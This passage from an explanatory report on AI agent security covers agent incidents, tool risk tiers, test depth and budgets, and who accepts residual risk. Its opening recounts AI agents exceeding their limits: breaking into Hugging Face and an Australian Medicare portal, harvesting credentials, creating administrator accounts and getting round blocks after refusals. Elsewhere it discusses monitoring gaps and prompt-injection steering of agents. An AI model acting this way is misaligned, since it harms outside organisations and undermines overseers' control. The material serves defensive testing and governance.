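On 27 June the first five links of the chain worked, at least partly. OpenAI had a record, an alert and responders who correctly identified the source, but nobody stopped the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the failed response in its title.

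That reading fits June better than it fits the attack itself. OpenAI reports no alert between 11 and 13 July. The first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers was at 04:38 on 11 July. The alert on 19 July came more than eight days later and concerned different activity. OpenAI made the connection only because two companies compared credentials.

The response on 19 July was also slow. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's storage, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. They also took full control of a host machine and created an administrator account.

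Revoking credentials had not been enough either. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to create new administrator credentials. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the main model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. A rehearsal should therefore check for every copy of an agent and every key that can produce new credentials.

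OpenAI could have tested some of this in advance. A harmless request to an outside address, sent from a test machine through Artifactory, would have shown whether such traffic raised an alert. The tester need not have known about the undiscovered flaws, because any internet connection from that environment was forbidden. A drill based on the June alert could have revealed that staff had no firm rule for stopping a run. Neither exercise would have shown that Hugging Face would be the target.

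OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which covers models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company improved its searches with hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate with the claim. An alert would also have achieved little if staff had again let the run continue.

Independent evidence covers only part of the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The decision of 27 June and the response of 19 July fall outside that period, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of them.

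### The Medicare portal

While reviewing older runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that another of its agents had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching government spending on medicines during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

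Nearly 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament show how long each step took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline:

| Step | Date in Australia | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June (18 June in the United States) | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | About 8 weeks |
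| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | About 4 weeks |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35½ hours |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 p.m. | About 4 days |

The portal was therefore still online 88 days after the break-in. Services Australia might never have noticed the breach by itself. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

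Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent was blocked and told "no" before it found a way around the blocks. An alert rule can catch these warning signs by looking for repeated refusals followed by an unusual success. Services Australia could have tested such a rule by having its own staff imitate the pattern. The agency was reviewing its logs in September to check OpenAI's account, so a lack of records was probably not the main problem.

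The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws, which staff said they checked daily. Sending a dated test message there in the early hours would have shown how long a report could wait. The shop should test its own published security address the same way, because an outsider may be the first to notice a fraud.

The contents of a report also need checking. OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing prepared for the minister on 18 September repeated this. But the company's later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Anyone who relied on the first statement would have had no reason to replace the credentials.

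OpenAI probably drew the boundary of its monitoring in the wrong place. According to its August report, the company's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on agents used for internal coding rather than on research runs like this one. If the tester had harmlessly simulated a break-in during a research run, the lack of an alert would have exposed the gap. The test would not have revealed the June break-in, which OpenAI could find only by searching old records.

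OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a forbidden way. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This one success shows that the new process can work, but testing it with seeded events would show how reliably it does.

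The search for older incidents goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age reports that it covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Reviewers can validate a search like this in the same way as a live monitor, by hiding imitation break-ins among the records. If they hide 100 and the search finds 80, it has probably found about four-fifths of the real ones too, provided the imitations are as hard to find.

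## Choosing the controls and tests that a tool's risk justifies

Carrying out all five activities on the refund tool would keep a small team busy for weeks. Few companies can spare that much time for every tool, and a weather lookup wouldn't justify it. A company therefore has to decide which tools deserve the effort, based on what each tool can do and the limits placed on it.

### What makes a tool risky

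Risk combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's communications and media regulator, lists factors under both headings. For a single tool, eight attributes matter most:

- Read or write access: a tool that only reads can't change a record, but it can still disclose one.
- Reversibility: staff can reinstate a cancelled order, but they can't recall an email that a stranger has read.
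- Money: the possible loss is the amount of each action multiplied by the number of actions before somebody stops them.
- Data sensitivity: a home address or a medical note does more damage in the wrong hands than a delivery date.
- Exposure to untrusted content: the more people who can write text that the agent reads, the more people can try to steer it.
- Autonomy: this is how much the agent decides and does before a person looks.
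- Reach: a credential may cover one customer's orders, every order in the shop, or systems that belong to other companies.
- Other tools available to the same agent: a harmless tool can become dangerous in combination, which is why threat modellers screen for private data, hostile text and outside communication in one agent.

Some attributes affect both the impact and the likelihood of harm. IMDA counts access to external systems under both, because an agent can leak data to those systems or overload them, and can also pick up hostile instructions from them.

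One extreme attribute should be enough to give a tool a high risk rating. A tool that can delete every backup is dangerous even if it handles no money and reads no outside text, and adding up or averaging points across attributes would hide that.

### How published schemes set tiers

OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high, based on factors such as write access, reversibility, required account permissions and financial impact. A high rating can trigger an automatic check before the tool runs, or a handover to a person. OpenAI says some actions, including large refunds, need human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. A developer who used only those four factors might rate a read-only customer search as low risk, because none of them covers how sensitive the data is.

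Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, which the university uses to classify every AI system before deployment, gives data more weight. Systems in the Low tier handle low-risk data and can only search, retrieve, summarise or cite. Systems in the High tier can act on sensitive data through tools, work across official records without human oversight, or do things that are hard to reverse. A High rating requires human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch. The wording is flawed because a system belongs to a tier if it has "any of" the listed features, so an agent that answers internal questions and also deletes records would fit both Low and High. A team should use the highest tier that applies.

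IMDA describes companies that sort agent tasks into risk tiers, but sets no tiers itself. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of IT support ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. In the lowest tier, which covers 60% of tickets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

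Dayos put password resets in the lowest tier because they are reversible. Staff can easily reset a password again, but that doesn't undo any harm done in the meantime. An intruder who talks the agent into resetting an employee's password could read that employee's email long before the next audit.

Khoo and colleagues rate capabilities, such as carrying out business transactions, instead of individual tools. They argue that many tools do the same thing, while a single server such as GitHub's allows many different actions, so rules written tool by tool would soon be inconsistent and out of date. Rating capabilities works well for company-wide policy but less well for setting a test budget, because "business transactions" covers both a refund tool with a £200 limit and one with no limit.

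In one method, teams score each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and have to address only the risks that reach a minimum score on both. In a worked example, an agent that researches topics on the web starts with 38 risks. Ten reach both minimums, and the team needs 17 controls to address them. But the minimum likelihood in that example is 4, so the team would not have to address a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 3. If a tool could ruin a company, its team should have to address the most severe risks whatever their likelihood score.

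Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* advises companies to keep every new agent out of production until it has passed a red-teaming scan. An agent that can make financial transactions gets more exhaustive testing than one that answers common questions from a fixed document. A security team reviews the results, and the developers have to fix serious findings and run the scan again. Each company defines its own risk tiers and pass marks. The scan is a form of abuse testing that covers hostile inputs but not system failures, so a refund agent could pass it and still pay a refund twice when the network loses a reply.

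OWASP scores vulnerabilities rather than tools. Its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System reached version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The assessor starts with the flaw's score on CVSS, the usual ten-point severity scale for software flaws. Ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its tools and its memory, each get 0, 0.5 or 1. The score then rises towards 10:

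uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 0.97 by default, on the assumption that someone has shown how to exploit the flaw. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial or untested ones, and 0.67 for controls that the company has validated and can enforce consistently.

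Suppose the refund server's missing ownership check has a CVSS score of 6.0 and the agent's features add up to 4. The uplift is 4 × 0.4 × 0.97, or about 1.55, so the final score is 7.6, which OWASP calls High. An untested control would lower the score to 6.3 and a validated one to 5.1, both Medium. OWASP gives full credit for a control only if the company has validated it, which is a sensible rule for any rating.

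The numbers themselves deserve less trust. OWASP warns that the scores only rank flaws, so the step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same as the step from 9 to 10, yet the formula adds and multiplies them as if it did. The 0.67 floor is a provisional judgement. The system is useful for deciding which findings to fix first, but not for deciding how much to test a new tool, because a tool with no known flaws has no score.

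Applied to the refund tool, with its £200 approval limit, the schemes give quite different answers:

| Scheme | Likely rating | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High for large refunds, arguably medium for small ones | A check or human approval before the riskier calls |
| Stanford | High | A tested kill switch, an annual review and human approval for spending |
| Dayos, as described by IMDA | Middle tier | An employee approves every refund |
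| Khoo and colleagues | A separate score for each risk | Controls for every risk above the two minimums |
| Microsoft | Whatever the company's own tiers give | More exhaustive abuse testing before release |
| OWASP | None for the tool, 7.6 for the missing ownership check | A place in the order of repairs |

Stanford and OpenAI disagree most about small refunds. Stanford's list of actions that need human approval includes spending, which would end all automatic refunds, whereas OpenAI mentions only large refunds. Neither accounts for how much this shop could lose.

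### What a tool's own safety labels leave out

Turning the four MCP labels (read-only, destructive, idempotent and open-world) directly into a risk rating can mislead, even when the labels are accurate and come from a trusted server.

A weather lookup and a search of the shop's customer records both only read data. The weather lookup carries the open-world label because it contacts an outside service, while the customer search stays within the shop's own database. Judged by their labels, the customer search is safer, even though it could expose every customer's address.

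The labels don't cover money, sensitive data, the credential behind the tool or the agent's other tools. They also stay the same when the shop raises its automatic refund limit from £200 to £2,000. A company can use them only as a reason to raise a rating. If a tool has a destructive label but its owner has rated it low, somebody should find out why. A read-only label should never lower a rating that the permissions and data justify.

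### A procedure for one tool

A team can get from a tool's attributes to a test plan in four steps.

1. Write down the worst credible outcome, with no credit for existing controls. An outcome is credible if an attacker, a fault or an honest mistake could cause it with the permissions that the tool really has.
2. Reduce that outcome with hard limits that cost little, such as fewer permissions, a maximum amount or a limit on the number of records. IMDA advises companies to prefer limits that don't depend on the model, for example by making a tool impossible to call instead of telling the agent not to call it.
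3. List the controls that the company still relies on. Beside each, write what it would lose if that control alone failed.
4. For each control, choose the activity that could show it failing, and set the depth of the test by the loss beside it.

Limits come before tests because they can make tests unnecessary. If the refund tool can't change where the money goes, there is no need to run 300 attacks that try to redirect it. IMDA's framework gives the example of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, a director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. As long as the cap works, the transfer can't exceed it, however badly the agent goes wrong.

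The table links each attribute to a suitable control and test.

| Attribute | Control | Activity | Depth for a high-risk tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | A credential that allows only the actions the task needs | Penetration testing | Try every forbidden action once |
| Irreversible effects | Approval by a person before the action | Abuse testing | Hundreds of runs, some with the approval queue slow or silent |
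| Money | Limits per order and per day, enforced by the server | Abuse testing with a script in place of the model | A few runs at the limit, just above it and with simultaneous requests |
| Sensitive data | Ownership checks, and fewer fields in each reply | Penetration testing | Try every kind of caller against every kind of record |
| Untrusted content | Limits that hold even if an attacker controls the model | Abuse testing | Hundreds of runs for each channel, with attacks that adapt |
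| Autonomy | Retry limits, and rules for stopping and asking a person | Failure testing | Dozens of runs for each fault |
| Reach | Limits on the rate of calls, and a way to switch the tool off | Monitoring validation | Seeded events in every system the tool can touch, and a timed shutdown |
| Other tools | Separate agents for tools that combine badly | Threat modelling | Review every pair of tools, and longer chains where data can flow |

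How thoroughly a control should be tested depends as much on the kind of control as on the size of the risk. A limit in ordinary code needs few test runs however much money it protects, while a control that depends on the model's judgement needs hundreds. A company that moves its most important controls into code therefore gets better protection and needs fewer test runs. The last row can require many tests, since ten tools make 45 pairs, which is another reason to give each agent few tools.

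### Four tools compared

Suppose the shop is considering four tools. One is a customer search for an internal assistant that helps support staff, so it has to cover all 200,000 customers.

| Tool | Worst credible outcome | Cheap hard limits | Controls still relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather lookup | A hostile reply steers the agent's next call | Pass on only numbers and a fixed list of weather words | The filter that discards everything else |
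| Read-only customer search | Someone copies all 200,000 customer records | No payment details, and 50 records an hour for each employee | Staff logins, the record limit and an alert for unusual searching |
| Refunds | Fraud of £200,000 a day | £200 per order without approval, and £20,000 a day in total | Both limits, the ownership check, the idempotency key, staff approval and the refund alert |
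| Shell on production servers | Loss of the live systems, their data and their backups | Replace the shell with a few fixed commands | The program that accepts only those commands |

A shell is a program that runs any command typed into it. The shop can't list every harmful command, so it can't test whether the agent would avoid them all. An approval step offers limited protection, because a tired engineer who approves 200 commands a day will eventually approve a bad one. The shop would do better to change the tool. If the agent mostly restarts one service and reads one log, it needs two commands with no free text, and the shop can test those thoroughly. The last column of the next table assumes the shop has made this change.

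"Light" means a few hours' work by the developers, and "full" means several days with at least one tester who didn't build the tool.

| Activity | Weather lookup | Customer search | Refunds | Fixed server commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Light | Full | Full | Full |
| Penetration testing | Light, on the filter | Full | Full | Full |
| Abuse testing | None | Full | Full | Light |
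| Failure testing | Light | Light | Full | Full |
| Monitoring validation | None | Full | Full | Full |

The weather tool's filter is the reason it gets almost no testing. If the shop lets the agent read whole weather reports, anyone who can write one can try to steer the agent, so the tool needs abuse testing alongside the agent's other tools.

Customer search gets nearly as much testing as refunds, even though it can't change anything, because a leak of 200,000 addresses couldn't be undone. The main protection is the record limit. With one stolen login, an intruder would need 4,000 hours of continuous searching to copy everything, which gives the alert more than five months to detect the theft.

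IMDA describes a suitable test for this kind of tool. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments, a property company, using seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. Testers logged in to restricted accounts and approached forbidden topics indirectly over several turns, for example by using an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. The comparison matters because an agent can disclose a figure without quoting the source document.

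The fixed commands need only light abuse testing because text can't change what they do. They still need full failure testing, since restarting a service at the wrong moment can damage data even if nobody intends harm.

### What the risk is worth in money

A rating of "high" doesn't show how much a company should spend. Suppose another shop runs the same refund tool without a daily cap, and its managers estimate a 10% chance each year of a fraud that costs £400,000. The expected loss is 0.1 × £400,000, or £40,000 a year.

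Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a well-known guide to such budgets in 2002. They examined two broad families of formulas for how spending lowers the chance of a breach. In both, the most profitable amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For this shop, that is a ceiling of roughly £14,700 a year.

The figure comes from assuming that each extra pound removes the same proportion, a, of the remaining risk. If E is the expected loss without any spending, the expected loss after spending z pounds is E × e^(−az). The shop should stop spending when the next pound would save exactly one pound, which happens at z = ln(aE)/a. As a share of E, that is ln(aE)/(aE), which peaks at 1/e when aE equals e. If security work is more or less effective than that, the best budget is smaller. Even at the maximum, the shop would spend about £14,700 and still expect to lose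 another £14,700 a year.

Suppose that a daily refund cap cuts the worst fraud from £400,000 to £10,000. The expected loss falls to £1,000 a year and the ceiling to about £370, which would barely pay for a morning of a tester's time. The cap takes only a few lines of code, and it seems to make testing unnecessary.

They have done so only if the cap works. If there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, perhaps because simultaneous requests slip past it or an old server ignores it, the shop still faces 5% of the £39,000 difference. A test with a 90% chance of revealing the defect is worth about £1,755 in the first year (0.05 × 0.9 × £39,000), so spending £600 on a day's testing is worthwhile. The £370 ceiling doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to further protection against the £10,000 loss, and that figure assumes the cap works.

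Gordon and Loeb's result also rests on assumptions that often fail for agent tools:

- Spending changes only the chance of a loss, not its size. A daily cap does the opposite.
- The first pounds spent do the most good, and each later pound does less.
- The company treats a 10% chance of losing £400,000 as no worse than a certain loss of £40,000. A shop that £400,000 would bankrupt shouldn't.
- The company counts only its own losses, and leaves out what a leaked address costs the customer.
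- Somebody knows the 10%. If the true figure lies anywhere between 2% and 30%, the ceiling lies anywhere between £2,900 and £44,100.

The 37% limit does not always hold either. In 2006, Jan Willemson constructed an example that met Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but in which spending up to half of the expected loss was justified. Under slightly looser conditions, the justified share could come arbitrarily close to 100%. Kjell Hausken showed in the same year that the limit can fail when early spending achieves little and later spending achieves more. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the limit holds whenever each extra pound removes the same or a shrinking proportion of the remaining risk.

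Security work can easily break that condition. If a safe test copy of the payment system costs £30,000, spending £15,000 on half of one achieves nothing. If the finished copy would let the shop remove the whole £40,000 risk, it is worth buying even at 75% of the expected loss. The 37% figure is better used as a prompt to justify a large budget than as a reason to refuse one.

### Low-risk tasks only, or the same tests for every tool

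The first of two serious objections to tiers is that high-risk tools shouldn't exist at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. If that is right, a long test report may lead managers to accept a dangerous tool they would otherwise have refused.

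The same agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before high-impact ones. They also propose that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person approve high-stakes ones as well. These rules would have little purpose if agents only ever did low-risk work, so the advice seems best understood as a starting point, with exceptions that an organisation has to justify.

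The agencies' doubts about evaluation are strongest where safety depends on the model's judgement, as with the production shell. They apply much less to the refund server's daily cap, which a tester can check without involving a model. A government department or power company has good reason to follow the advice strictly, because its worst outcomes may have no useful limit. The shop can reasonably allow automatic refunds if it has tested the limits and can afford to lose £20,000 in a day. It should still consider whether each task needs an agent. A web form with fixed rules could refund most lost parcels without the risk of a customer persuading a model to make an exception.

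The opposite objection is that tiers let mistakes through. Developers have an incentive to rate their own tools low, and a tool rated too low doesn't get the tests that would have revealed the error. Testing every tool equally avoids this, but leaves less time for the riskiest ones. A company with 200 tools and 400 days of testers' time could give each tool two days, which isn't enough to build and run the split-refund test. If it spent half a day on every tool instead, it would have 300 days left, or 20 days for each of its 15 riskiest tools.

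That half-day should cover the checks that software can run on every tool, such as a code scan, a search for exposed credentials and a call without a valid login. To check the ratings themselves, the company could have someone from another team re-rate 30 randomly chosen low-rated tools without seeing the first rating. Even if all 30 ratings agree, up to about 10% of the low ratings could still be wrong, by the 3/n rule. If several differ, the company should review the rest before relying on them.

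### When to test again

A test result applies to the version the team tested. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events should trigger a new review. Its examples are technical changes (such as a model update), business changes, signs of worse performance, and new legal requirements. It also suggests a lighter review for minor changes and a full one for changes to the model or its autonomy.

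IMDA gives prompt refinements as an example of a minor change. This is risky, because a small prompt change is what allowed the $80 camera sale in the attack on Google's payment protocol. It is safer to ask which controls a change could affect, however small it looks:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, model setting or prompt | Abuse tests, and failure tests that depend on the agent's decisions |
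| New version of the refund server | The grid of callers and orders, the limit tests and the lost-reply test |
| New credential or permission | The forbidden actions, and the timed shutdown |
| Change at the payment company | Failure tests, and the comparison of payment records |
| New tool, or a new source of text | The threat model, then abuse tests that use the new route |
| Higher refund limit | The worst-case loss, the limit tests and the alert thresholds |
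| New alert rule or staff rota | A seeded event and a response drill |
| A real fraud or near miss | The test that should have caught it |

Changing the prompt can't alter a limit in the refund server, so it doesn't require retesting the daily cap. Most of these tests can run automatically. The shop can run the grid and the limit tests every night and the response drills twice a year.

High-risk tools also need scheduled reviews, because some changes happen without warning. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, and employees forget what to do in an emergency. Stanford requires a review every year for its High tier, which seems the longest reasonable interval when models change every few months.

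### Who should do the testing

The people who built a tool understand it best, but they share the assumptions that went into it. An engineer who believes only the agent can reach the refund server won't think of calling it directly.

The more judgement a test involves, the more independent the tester needs to be. The developers can test the daily cap themselves, since the server either holds the extra refund or pays it, and anyone can repeat the test. Someone else should write the abuse tests, because whoever wrote the prompt tends to choose attacks that it already handles. Someone outside the team on duty needs to organise the response drills.

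In Microsoft's process, the developers submit their scan results to a separate security team. This check is useful only if the security team chooses the attacks and the pass mark beforehand, because otherwise it sees only what the developers decided to test. IMDA gives the cybersecurity team more of the work, including threat modelling and red teaming, while the product team remains responsible for testing before release.

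The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with privileged access. For the shop, a yearly outside penetration test of the refund server is probably enough, and the weather lookup doesn't need one. An outside tester is independent of the developers but may not be independent of the customer paying for the test, so the contract should let the tester report directly to whoever will accept the remaining risk.

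### What formal rules require

Few binding rules mention agent tools specifically. The US is preparing some of the most detailed guidance as overlays, which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as still only proposed. The only overlay draft on the page is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. NIST renamed the project after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but did not change its earlier publications.

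Companies don't need to wait for the overlays, because the general catalogue already covers threat modelling, penetration testing and tests of monitoring. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their systems, with or without an agent. The Singaporean framework and the advice from the Australian agency and its partners are voluntary.

Older laws and contracts can be stricter. Article 32 of both the EU and UK General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to test regularly how well their security measures work, where the risk makes that appropriate. This matters for the customer search. The payment card industry's security standard requires many systems that handle card data to have a penetration test at least once a year and after significant changes. A refund tool that sends only an order number and an amount may fall outside that standard, so the shop should check with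 its payment company whether it applies.

### Who accepts the risk that remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the company has put its controls in place and tested them. IMDA notes that some will always remain and that the organisation has to decide whether it is tolerable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want policies to state who owns the residual risk.

Whoever accepts a tool's risk should be accountable for the loss and have the authority to switch the tool off. For refunds, that is probably the finance director. The engineer who built the tool has neither the budget nor the authority, and the security team can describe the risk but shouldn't accept it for another department. For customer search, the executive responsible for customer data should decide. Even that executive can't accept a privacy risk on behalf of 200,000 customers who don't know about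 it, so the law sets a minimum standard that the company can't waive.

The decision should fit on one page and contain figures. For the refund tool it might read as follows:

- Accepted loss: up to £20,000 a day in wrongful automatic refunds.
- Evidence: the cap held in every limit test, including simultaneous requests, and the slowest drill stopped refunds within 30 minutes.
- Known gap: the agent can't tell whether a kettle really arrived cracked, so some dishonest claims will succeed.
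- Conditions: automatic refunds stop if the cap test fails or if nobody is on call.
- Accepted by: the finance director, for 12 months or until someone raises a limit, whichever comes first.

Without the expiry date, a decision made for a new tool with a £200 limit could still apply years later, when the agent has a different model and five more tools, and the limit has risen to £2,000.
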